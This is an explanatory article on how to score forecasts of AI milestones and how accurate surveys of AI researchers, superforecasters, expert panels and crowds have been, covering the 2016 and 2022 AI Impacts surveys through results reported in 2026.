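| Angry Birds | Did not happen | Rounding down | 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Angry Birds | Did not happen | Interpolating | 80% | 0.64 | 1.61 |

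Rounding down always lowers the stated probability, so it worsens forecasters' scores on events that happened and improves them on events that did not. Levermore says that it unfairly penalises the experts, which is true for Python, but for Angry Birds it cuts their penalty by more than half. Across these two milestones, rounding down gives a better average Brier score (0.53) than interpolation (0.61).

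A scorer can avoid interpolating by scoring the stated dates directly. Taggart and colleagues show that a 10%, 50% or 90% date can still be scored under censoring. For a 50% date, the penalty is half the gap between forecast and outcome, with both capped at the cut-off. The 50% date for Angry Birds was year 4, and the event had not happened by the cut-off at year 5.5, so the penalty is half of 1.5 years, or 0.75. They also prove that no such score exists for a forecaster's average expected date, because the average depends on how far the curve extends beyond the cut-off, where it can't be checked.

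### Who decides whether it happened?

These scores depend on which milestones are judged to have happened. The survey asked what labs could build if they chose to, but Levermore could check only what they had built and made public. The Angry Birds milestone may have been feasible but never attempted. If so, the interpolated forecast of 80% should receive a penalty of 0.04 instead of 0.64. Levermore's best estimate was that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15.

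Other milestones were vaguely worded. One called for a high-school history essay that would earn high grades and get past plagiarism detectors. The description does not specify how high the grades must be, which detectors count or how often the system must succeed. Levermore ruled that AI had not done this by February 2023, citing a teacher who gave two ChatGPT essays 9 out of 20 or less. Some readers disagreed, and one had a history teacher mark another ChatGPT essay, which got 5 out of 9, a strong pass but hardly a high grade. The interpolated forecast for this milestone was 38%, which gives a Brier score of 0.14 if the answer is no and 0.38 if it is yes. When Levermore changed his mind on just two other milestones, his overall Brier score for the forecasts moved from 0.19 to 0.21.

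Wrong rulings also weaken the incentive to forecast honestly. Suppose a judge records 3% of outcomes incorrectly. For an event that is certain to happen, a forecast of 99.9% then has an average log loss of 0.21 nats, compared with 0.13 for a forecast of 97%, so forecasters would score better by understating their confidence. An error rate of 3% is realistic, since Paleka and colleagues mention a rate of 1 to 5% for one automated system that settled questions by searching the web.

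### Compared with what?

A Brier score means little without a baseline to compare it with. Answering 50% to everything gives 0.25, and choosing probabilities at random gives 0.33 on average, but these are weak baselines. Paleka and colleagues note that someone who always states the true base rate b can expect a score of b(1 − b). By Levermore's count, 10 of 32 milestones (31%) happened, so stating 31% for every milestone would have scored 0.215, about the same as the 0.21 he published for the experts. This baseline is demanding, because nobody could have known the 31% figure in 2016, but it shows that 0.21 is not impressive in itself.

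A "no change" forecast made in 2016, giving every milestone a 0% chance, would have scored 0.31. Over a short period in which only one milestone in twenty arrived, the same forecast would score 0.05 and look very accurate, though making it takes no skill. Scores from different sets of questions are therefore comparable only if each comes with a baseline for its own set.

Trend extrapolation is a stronger baseline for judging experts where there is a measured history, such as falling error rates in speech recognition. The forecaster extends the trend and uses the method's past errors to set the range of uncertainty. Folding laundry has no such history, but the forecaster can use the rate at which earlier milestones arrived instead. If 10 of 32 milestones arrived in 5.5 years, each pending milestone had about a 6.6% chance of arriving in a given year. At that rate, each of the remaining 22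 had a 29% chance of arriving within the next five years. Experts improve on this simple calculation only if their forecasts score better than assigning 29% to every remaining milestone.

Levermore built his comparison forecasters from the survey itself. Some used the experts' dates stretched or shrunk by a factor of 1.2 or 1.5, which tests whether the experts were too early or too late overall. Another shuffled the same forecasts among the milestones, which tests whether the experts knew which would come first. He shuffled only once, so the result depends heavily on luck. Several thousand shuffles would have shown how often chance alone does as well as the experts.

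### Thirty-two milestones are not thirty-two tests

Five of the ten milestones that Levermore counted as met consist of producing text or code: writing Python, explaining moves in a game, and answering three kinds of question. A large language model can do all five. A forecaster in 2016 would therefore have got most of them right or most of them wrong, depending on whether they foresaw language models.

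Statisticians express this as an effective number of tests. If every pair of n outcomes has correlation ρ, the average carries about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent outcomes. With 32 milestones and a correlation of 0.2, that is 4.4. The 0.2 is only an illustration, but even 0.1 leaves fewer than eight. The uncertainty grows accordingly. For 32 independent milestones, the share that happened would be 31% with a standard error of 8 percentage points. For 4.4 the standard error is 22 points, which is compatible with almost any view of the experts short of calling them hopeless. The uncertainty bands that Dimitriadis and colleagues draw around calibration curves also assume independent cases, so they would be too narrow here.

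When many forecasts depend on the same event, gambling on that event can also improve a forecaster's chance of ranking first. Paleka and colleagues give the example of forecasting 2025 American politics before the 2024 election. An honest forecaster averages over both possible winners. One who assumes a particular winner will do terribly half the time, but has a better chance of finishing first among many competitors. The winner of a 2022 contest admitted to arranging answers with this in mind. An AI forecaster could similarly bet everything on one technique, so whoever ranks first after a breakthrough may just have bet on it. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that no single event determines all the results.

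Grouping related questions also helps. Taggart and colleagues compared two flood-forecasting systems at eight places on the same rivers. Because the same rain affects all eight places, they first averaged the eight scores from each forecast, which still left 665 averages to compare. Averaging the AI milestones' scores within groups such as language, games and robotics would leave only a handful.

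### Testing a proxy measure

Human forecasters state probabilities, but a model's loss or benchmark score can't be evaluated as a forecast until someone supplies a rule for converting it into a probability, such as "at a benchmark score of 60, a task of this kind has a 40% chance of being feasible". The rule has to be fixed before the outcomes are known. Otherwise, someone could interpret the loss or score afterwards to match whatever happened.

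Researchers can use past tasks to fit the rule that turns readings into probabilities. For each task, they record the reading on a given date and whether AI could do the task by then. They must include tasks that AI could not do, since a rule fitted only to successes would put every probability at 100%. They can fit the rule with isotonic regression, provided that better readings never make success less likely. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of such methods, notes that isotonic regression minimises the Brier score on the data used to fit it, so a good score on those data is not evidence that the rule will work on other tasks.

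The evidence has to come from new tasks. Taggart and colleagues followed this procedure for forecasts of when the wind in Botany Bay, Sydney, would first exceed 15 knots. They fitted a correction to a weather model's forecasts on data from 2023, then applied it unchanged to 2024, where it reduced the average penalty from 6.02 hours to 2.66. They had a forecast for every day of the year, and the wind reached 15 knots on 73% of the days in 2023. They warn that rarer events would need more data, and AI milestones are much rarer.

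The new tasks should also come later than the ones used to fit the rule. If a researcher splits a list of tasks at random, essay writing may end up in the fitting set and question answering in the test set. The fitted rule then already reflects the arrival of language models, which it was supposed to predict. For the same reason, Paleka and colleagues insist that all the fitting data come from before all the test data. Researchers need not wait decades for later outcomes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls for tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months ahead, which would supply new outcomes every year.

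A proxy must then beat the baselines, including a rule based on the date alone. Benchmark scores and the number of tasks AI can do both rise over the years, so almost anything that rises with time, even the calendar year, will seem to predict success. A proxy is informative only if it predicts better than the date does. A measure such as a model's overall loss has the same value for every task, so a rule based on it will give laundry and translation the same probability unless it also uses information about each task. Without that information, the rule could be perfectly calibrated, like the forecaster who gave every cardinal 1%, and still not show which task will come first.

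Forecasting a date from a proxy also requires forecasting the proxy itself. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a benchmark score will reach a level by 2030 at which 90% of tasks like the one in question are feasible, and a 40% chance that it will stall at a level where 30% are. The probability that the task is feasible by 2030 is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66%. A forecaster who assumed the higher score would say 90%, and would be overconfident even if the rule linking scores to tasks were correct.

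## How accurate have surveys of AI researchers been?

Researchers have been predicting human-level AI for almost as long as the field has existed. In a 1957 talk, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1960 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines able to take over the hardest problems of science would arrive in 1978. Marvin Minsky, another AI founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

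Such dates gave AI researchers a reputation for over-optimism. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, checked the original texts and found this reputation only partly deserved. Simon's 1960 sentence comes from a passage in which he expected people to keep an advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service. Minsky's most famous prediction, that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away, appeared in a 1970 *Life* article. Minsky denied having said it, and the reporter made at least one factual error in the article, calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

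The optimism also faded early. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists answered the first known expert survey on when computers would reach adult human intelligence. 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later still. The median answer therefore lay between 1992 and 2022, which was too early, but the largest group, which expected it after 2022, was right. Muehlhauser's impression is that few experts treated human-level AI as a medium-term prospect after about 1973. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, which imitated specialists' decisions in narrow jobs. Researchers introduced the term "AI winter" at a 1984 panel to warn against hype.

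Collections of individual predictions are a poor test of expertise, because they depend on who chose to publish a prediction and who went looking for predictions. Of the 65 predictions in the collection Muehlhauser examined, 46 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists (5), a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s (18) and the people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012 (23). According to Breezyscroll's summary, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's 2012 analysis of collected predictions found that experts' long-range forecasts were no more accurate than the public's. But nobody had built human-level AI by 2012, so every prediction of it was either already wrong or still pending. Surveys since 2016 allow a better test because they ask about narrower milestones.

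### The 2016 survey after six and a half years

Levermore compared his count of 10 achieved milestones with the number the experts had expected by then. He estimated by eye the probability implied by the median dates for each milestone. He put four milestones at about 5%, fourteen at 15%, six at 30%, five at 55%, two at 80% and one at 90%. These probabilities add up to about nine, so the experts had the overall pace about right.

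His verdicts also show whether the milestones that experts thought likelier happened more often:

| Chance the experts gave | Milestones | Happened | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 10–49% | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| 50–89% | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The shares rise with the forecasts, as they should. In the third row, AI had learned to group pictures of unfamiliar objects, sort very long lists and answer simple factual questions. It had not mastered StarCraft, Angry Birds, laundry or learning Atari games in 20 minutes.

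Levermore's stretched and shrunk versions of the experts' dates all scored worse than the originals:

| Change to every date | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| None | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times later | 0.25 |
| 1.5 times later | 0.27 |

Levermore took this as a modest reason to trust the experts' dates for milestones not yet reached, and to distrust dates more than 1.5 times nearer or further away than theirs. But the test is coarser than it looks because he rounded down instead of interpolating, so making the dates 1.2 times sooner changes the forecast for only three milestones: phone banking, Angry Birds and grouping pictures.

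The evidence that experts knew which tasks would come first is weaker. Levermore shuffled the forecasts at random once and got a score of 0.31, which is worse than the average of 0.27 that his method gives across all possible shuffles. About one shuffle in nine scores at least as well as the experts did, so they may have known something about the order of the tasks, but their score could also have been luck.

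In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the same survey later in 2023 and found its accuracy "mind-boggling". He compared the year each milestone happened with the experts' 50% date. By his count, six forecasts were too early and six too late, which suggests no general bias. Angry Birds was the only milestone still unmet after the date by which the experts had been 90% sure it would happen. The dates in his table show that at least seven forecasts were too early, since five milestones were overdue and two had arrived a year late, but the errors still run in both directions.

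The two graders disagree about one milestone, the high-school history essay. Levermore ruled that AI had not reached it, while Alexander dated it to 2023, exactly the experts' 50% date, and considered it their most impressive success. But accepting Alexander's verdict would worsen the experts' Brier score, to 0.24. Levermore's method rounds down, which gives the essay a forecast of only 10%, so AI reaching the milestone would count as a surprise.

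### The 2022 survey

Only about 6% of the people who answered the summer 2022 survey had also taken part in 2016. Alexander graded the 2022 answers too, and the results were much worse. All nine milestones that had happened came sooner than the 50% date. Eight of them fell outside the experts' 90% range, meaning that respondents had given them less than a 10% chance of happening so soon.

The eight milestones that arrived before their 10% dates are evidence against the experts, because well-calibrated forecasters should expect only about three in 32 ever to arrive that early. The earliest 50% date in the 2022 survey was 2024, for Angry Birds, so no milestone could have been late when Alexander was writing in 2023, and the absence of late ones doesn't count against the experts.

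Three of the nine had already happened when the survey went out. In 2019, the poker program Pluribus beat professionals, including a World Series of Poker champion, and Alexander dates both simple Python programming and grouping unfamiliar pictures to 2021. Grace had kept these milestones so that the two surveys would match. Respondents expected the poker milestone in 2027 and the other two in 2025.

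Alexander considered whether these were unfair trick questions. Respondents might have assumed that nobody would ask about something already done, and read the question as meaning something harder. But OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months after the survey closed, and it met five further milestones, according to the judges whose rulings Alexander used. Respondents had expected those five to take between four and ten years, about as long as they expected for other hard problems, so misreading cannot explain all the errors. Because a single model met all five, though, they are closer to one large surprise than to five separate ones.

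Alexander's count also slightly understates how many milestones arrived earlier than the 2022 respondents expected. It leaves out transcribing speech and generating a video from a new angle, which he had marked as achieved when he graded the 2016 survey. The 2022 respondents expected both in 2027, so including them raises the count from nine to eleven.

Experts also did poorly at predicting the order in which AI would master tasks. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order they expected and the actual order. In both surveys, respondents expected Angry Birds to be among the first tasks mastered, and in 2022 they ranked it first.

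### Do experts just name a comfortable distance?

Alexander suspects that the 2016 respondents were lucky. He cites Platt's Law, a joke that forecasters always put transformative AI about 30 years away. Someone with no real view might likewise say "six years" to mean that a problem is hard but solvable. That person would predict 2022 if asked in 2016 and 2028 if asked in 2022. If the event happened in 2023, the first forecast would look much better than the second, although the same thinking produced both.

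The two surveys allow a test. If researchers had a particular year in mind and learned nothing new, the predicted dates should have stayed put between 2016 and 2022. If they were naming a fixed distance, the dates should have slipped by six years. The median slip was three years, exactly halfway. (The mean was only about one year, because the dates for two mathematics milestones and a bestselling novel moved 14 to 29 years earlier.)

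That median combines two very different groups of milestones. In Alexander's table, 12 of the 32 slipped by five years or more, close to the six years expected if forecasts stayed the same distance away, and another 9 moved by a year or less. Round numbers explain much of the split. The median forecast was exactly ten years for 15 milestones in 2016 and exactly five years for 16 in 2022. A task that stayed at "five years" or "ten years" slipped by six years, while one that went from "ten years" to "five years" moved only from 2026 to 2027, which looks like a steady forecast. Researchers seem to have picked among a few convenient numbers, and sometimes picked a smaller one as AI improved.

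Forecasts of high-level machine intelligence fit less well with the theory that experts always place it a fixed number of years away. If the distance were fixed, the forecast date would have moved to 2067 in the 2022 survey. It hardly changed, and in the 2023 survey it moved 13 years earlier. I. J. Good's forecasts fit the theory better. In 1959 he predicted a useful artificial brain in about 20 years, and in 1970 he predicted an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 24 years.

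The theory describes roughly a third of the milestones well, and it helps explain why similar answers scored so differently in the two surveys. But it doesn't show that researchers ignore events, since their dates for mathematics, in particular, moved much further than a habit of speech could explain.

### The ten-year forecasts fall due

Grace and colleagues collected answers to the 2016 survey between 3 May and 28 June, so its ten-year forecasts came due by the end of June 2026. How much the experts expected by then depends on how they were asked. Respondents who named years put the 50% date within ten years for 28 of the 32 milestones. The combined forecast, which also includes people who gave probabilities for fixed years, puts it within ten years for only 20. For composing a Top 40 song, the first group's 50% date was ten years away, while the second group gave a 27.5% chance within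 ten years.

The following count is this reference's own, based on the full task descriptions in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). A task counts as feasible if a lab could build a system to do it within a year, so a system that appears by mid-2027 can still count, and all negative verdicts are provisional.

| Status | Milestones | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Met | The ten on which Levermore and Alexander agree; the history essay; the Putnam mathematics competition | 12 |
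| Disputed | Producing publishable theorems | 1 |
| Unmet in 2023, undecided for 2026 | Five language and perception tasks; six game tasks; three robot tasks; two song tasks; a bestselling novel; deciphering an unknown language; finding the physical laws of a virtual world | 19 |

Alexander dates the first of the ten agreed milestones, winning at poker, to 2019. Three more came in 2021: grouping unfamiliar pictures, generating video from a new angle and writing simple Python. The other six came in 2022: transcribing speech, sorting long lists, explaining moves in a game and answering three kinds of question.

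The history essay should also count as achieved by now. GPT-5.2 had matched industry professionals on GDPval by February 2026, and a model that can do that could very likely earn a high grade in a school history class. There is still some room for argument about whether its essay would pass plagiarism detectors, which the task also requires.

The verdict on the Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, is inferred from AI's performance on comparable and harder problems. The milestone requires AI to do as well as the best human entrants on problems with known solutions. In 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). In 2026 AI helped to prove results that professional mathematicians had failed to prove for generations.

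Those proofs do not quite settle whether AI has reached the theorem milestone, which requires it to prove theorems worthy of top journals "routinely and autonomously", and also to come up with the theorems. The famous results of 2026 answered questions that people had posed, and mathematicians guided some of the work. People who think finding the proof is the essential part will count the milestone as met, but those who think research depends as much on choosing what to prove can reasonably disagree.

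Both graders marked the remaining 19 tasks as unmet in 2023. Those judgments are most likely to be out of date for the language tasks, such as translating as well as a fluent bilingual with no training in translation, or handling phone banking without annoying customers more than human staff do. Language models have improved so much since then that some of these tasks have probably been met, but confirming this would require testing models against the tasks' exact wording.

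The 2016 forecasts can still be scored within limits. Applying Levermore's rule to the answers of experts who named years gives nine milestones a 90% chance of being met within ten years, 19 a 50% chance and four a 10% chance, or about 18 expected successes by mid-2026. It is reasonably certain that twelve have been met, so the experts were right about the total if around six of the disputed or undecided milestones have also been met.

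Most of the undecided milestones cannot change the Brier score, because a forecast of 50% costs 0.25 whatever happens. The score depends mainly on five tasks to which the experts gave a 90% chance: phone banking, StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes and folding laundry. If AI has met none of them, the score is 0.30, worse than answering 50% to everything. If it has met all five, the score is 0.18. The experts need three of the five to beat 0.25, or four if the theorem milestone also counts as met, since they gave that only a 10% chance. (These figures treat the novel and the unknown language as unmet.)

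The outcomes so far give some support to the experts' ranking. Of the 20 milestones the combined forecast placed within ten years, at least nine (45%) have been met. Of the 12 it placed later, at least three (25%) have been met: generating video from a new angle, explaining moves in a game and the Putnam math competition. Decisions on the unresolved tasks could widen or remove this difference.

### Mathematics came early, robots and games late

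Levermore had already noticed in 2023 that AI was moving faster than the experts expected in text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics. Mathematics has since made the contrast much sharper. The table gives the 50% dates of respondents who named years:

| Task | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produce theorems for top journals | 2066 | 2037 | Disputed in 2026 |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2051 | 2027 | Met |
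| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Unmet in 2023 |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2021 | 2025 | Unmet in 2023 |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | Late 2021 | 2027 | Unmet in 2023 |
| Outrun the fastest people over 5 km | 2026 | 2032 | Unmet in 2023 |

In 2016 the experts gave AI a 10% chance of reaching the Putnam milestone by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2051, but AI reached it before 2031. They were too optimistic about folding laundry, even though the survey set a modest standard, the quality and speed of the median clothing-store employee. Alexander's table wrongly describes that standard as folding "as well as the best humans".

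Respondents seem to have ranked tasks by how hard they are for people. In Alexander's reading of the 2016 answers, they gave about three years to tasks that sounded easy, five to ten to tasks of middling difficulty, and about 50 to tasks that sounded hard. Almost anyone can learn to fold a shirt or play Angry Birds, while publishing in a top mathematics journal takes years of training. That ranking turned out to be a poor guide to which tasks would be hard for machines.

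The game milestones also have conditions that make them harder than their short names suggest. The Go milestone required AI to beat the best players after playing only as many games as they had, which the survey put at about 50,000 for the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself. Another milestone allowed less than ten minutes of practice at a randomly chosen computer game. These tasks test how quickly a system learns, and AI can learn slowly even when it plays superbly after long training. Labs may also have had little reason to attempt some of the milestones, though this is less likely for laundry folding, since a robot that folded clothes as fast as a shop worker would find buyers.

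By 2022 researchers had noticed the progress in mathematics and moved their Putnam date 24 years earlier, to 2027, one of the better forecasts in an otherwise poor round. They were much more cautious about original work. In the 2023 survey, they expected AI to take 22 years to prove publishable theorems and 27 years to solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, according to VentureBeat. The 22-year figure implies 2045, later than the 2037 forecast of the year before, but the two dates are not directly comparable because the 2023 figure combines both forms of the question.

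Todd reports a median date of about 2054 from the December 2024 survey. That is four years later than the median from the autumn 2023 survey, which took place only a little more than a year earlier. If respondents had forecast the same number of years ahead both times, the median would have moved by only about one year.

AI solved the first such problem within two years of the survey. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and by October, Todd writes, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis among the long-standing problems resolved that year with substantial help from AI, along with a second version of the Navier–Stokes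 problem and Paul Erdős's conjecture about unit distances.

AI solved several famous problems in the same year, about 28 years before the median date, which is stronger evidence against the forecast than a single early result would have been. Many people outside the survey were just as surprised. Todd had put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at 7%. He says he had expected a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and having new insights. The surveyed researchers appear to have assumed the same, since in 2022 they put ten years between matching the best Putnam entrants and producing publishable theorems. The Navier–Stokes problem was solved little more than a year after Gemini's gold-medal score.

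## How accurate have superforecasters and expert panels been?

Superforecasters have a track record of accurate forecasts, which AI researchers may lack, but they usually don't have the researchers' specialist knowledge. Most earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical tournament that IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, ran in the 2010s. Others did very well on a public forecasting website (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters' advantage in geopolitics lasted several years, but an early series of contests suggested it might not carry over to AI.

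Between 2021 and 2023 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI's scores on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and that superforecasters were the furthest off. Steinhardt's own predictions and those of the crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting website, were the best calibrated. In the second year machine-learning researchers' forecasts improved, but superforecasters underestimated progress again.

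### The 2022 tournament

The largest comparison of superforecasters and experts is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first forecast alone, then superforecasters and specialists discussed the questions in separate groups. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists, and the members of the combined groups debated the questions again and submitted new individual forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

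By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. Four concerned AI's results on tests: MATH, MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects), QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute published the probability that each group had given to what actually happened:

| Test | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
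|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts gave the true outcomes about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The experts' average logarithmic loss was 1.6 nats per question, and the superforecasters' was 2.6.

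The Olympiad result needs some caution because the tournament asked for the year in which AI would win gold, so the question could have an answer by 2025 only if AI won early. Without that question, the averages are 30% for the experts and 12% for the superforecasters, so the gap between the groups remains. But all four results reflect the rise of large language models, so they are closer to one independent test than to four.

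### How both groups came out equal

Over all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Part of the explanation is that a few questions have little effect on an overall score. If one group's Brier score were worse by 0.10 on four questions out of 38, its overall score would be worse by only about 0.01. The other part is that specialists expected faster technological progress than superforecasters did in climate as well as in AI, and in climate that made them less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed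 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. General scepticism about new technology would explain the superforecasters' results in both fields. If that is the explanation, the experts' lead on AI is weaker evidence of their knowledge of AI than it seems.

Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have placed them around the 3rd percentile of participants. Yet individual participants failed to beat two rules that require no judgment, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that move slowly, and sensible caution lowers a forecaster's score on such questions. Someone who gives a 5% chance to each of twenty disasters, none of which occurs, loses a few points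 on every one, while the "no change" rule loses none. The "no change" rule would have failed badly on the AI tests, where scores changed a lot.

The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. The institute found weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of "no change", and no evidence that it beat a forecast that the trend would continue. Taking the median cancels errors in opposite directions, so it helps little when almost everyone errs in the same direction, as forecasters did on AI and hydrogen.

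The organisers also hoped to learn whose long-range views to trust, but they found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the risks facing humanity by 2100. A question due to resolve in 2030 bears more directly on human-level AI. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists.

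### A standing panel of experts

In June 2025 the same institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects forecasts every month. It started with 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Unlike AI Impacts, LEAP's organisers chose people whom policymakers might consult. Panelists also put in more work than AI Impacts respondents. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and experts wrote 460,000 words explaining their answers.

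For many numerical questions, panelists give a median, a value they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below, and a value they think it has a 25% chance of exceeding. These answers show both how uncertain each panelist is and how much panelists disagree, which a single published date does not. Murphy and colleagues calculate that individuals' uncertainty accounts for 49% of the total variation in the forecasts, and disagreement between individuals for the other 51%. When asked whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040, a quarter of experts gave a probability of at least 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%.

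The median forecast was 60%, which looks reasonable now that AI has solved one, but the timing was a surprise. A 60% chance spread evenly over fifteen years is about 6% a year, and the solution came little more than a year after the panel began.

Forecasts on two benchmark questions were less accurate. FrontierMath consists of problems that might take a mathematics PhD student several days. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. According to Todd, the best score had reached 94% by September 2026, and roughly three-quarters of the experts had given a lower median for 2030. The comparison is slightly unfair to the experts because the test has since changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A model cannot score on a problem whose official answer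 is wrong, so the corrected test may allow higher scores. This could explain some of the gap, but it hardly explains why AI passed the 2030 forecast the year after it was made.

The panel was further off on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%.

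These percentages are uncertain because the test set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, as a reader commenting on the institute's article pointed out. Five out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58%. The question also used the best score by any model, and the best of many noisy results tends to benefit from luck. Panelists were predicting that record score, so their forecast was still too low, but programming ability may have improved less than the jump from 14% suggests.

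### The question about rapid progress

The first version of the white paper misreported the panel's most quotable result, giving 23% as the average expert's probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. Panelists had instead estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would, in 2030, choose "rapid" over "moderate" or "slow" as the best description of events. Yarrow Bouchard raised the problem in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), and the blogger titotal worked through the consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

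A percentage of people is not a probability, and the two can differ a good deal. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, 90% of the panel will recognise it, and if it doesn't, 20% will choose "rapid" anyway. The share of the panel to expect is then

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

The institute scores answers by their squared error, so 36% would be this person's best answer. If it used absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the likelier of the two outcomes. Few panelists probably did this calculation during a long survey, and one superforecaster admitted to misreading the question. Some people probably gave a probability and others a share, so nobody can recover what the average expert believed.

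The institute corrected the wording but defended the design, because people may not agree in 2030 on whether progress was "rapid", while a panel's votes can be counted and used to score the forecasts. titotal accepts that some questions should be scoreable, and suggests asking for the plain probability as well. Bouchard also objected that even the "slow" scenario includes household robots that make coffee and load dishwashers, which could lead panelists to treat considerable progress as the minimum. The dispute concerns one of 18 questions and does not affect the benchmark forecasts.

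Panelists have since come to expect faster progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey from April and May 2026, in which superforecasters had raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 by about twice as much as experts had. Superforecasters also gave earlier dates than experts for when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks. Their reputation for underestimating AI by more than experts do may therefore not hold for their current forecasts.

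### An enthusiastic crowd and a single deadline

The website AI Digest ran a simpler exercise. Starting in December 2024, it invited people to forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025, and 421 did. They were a self-selected group, whom it had reached mainly through X and its newsletter. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI helped to analyse the results:

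| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, with human experts at 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
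| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Respondents' forecasts were nearly exact on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. Some who underestimated Cybench had argued that companies would be reluctant to publish high scores because these would suggest that their models were dangerous.

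The combined FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, partly through luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the record from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual score among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards.

Respondents made their worst error on revenue, which they underestimated. The survey quoted an outdated revenue figure, and the true starting point was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, so they would have forecast at most $19 billion even from the right starting point. Revenue actually grew almost fivefold. Respondents also greatly overestimated public concern.

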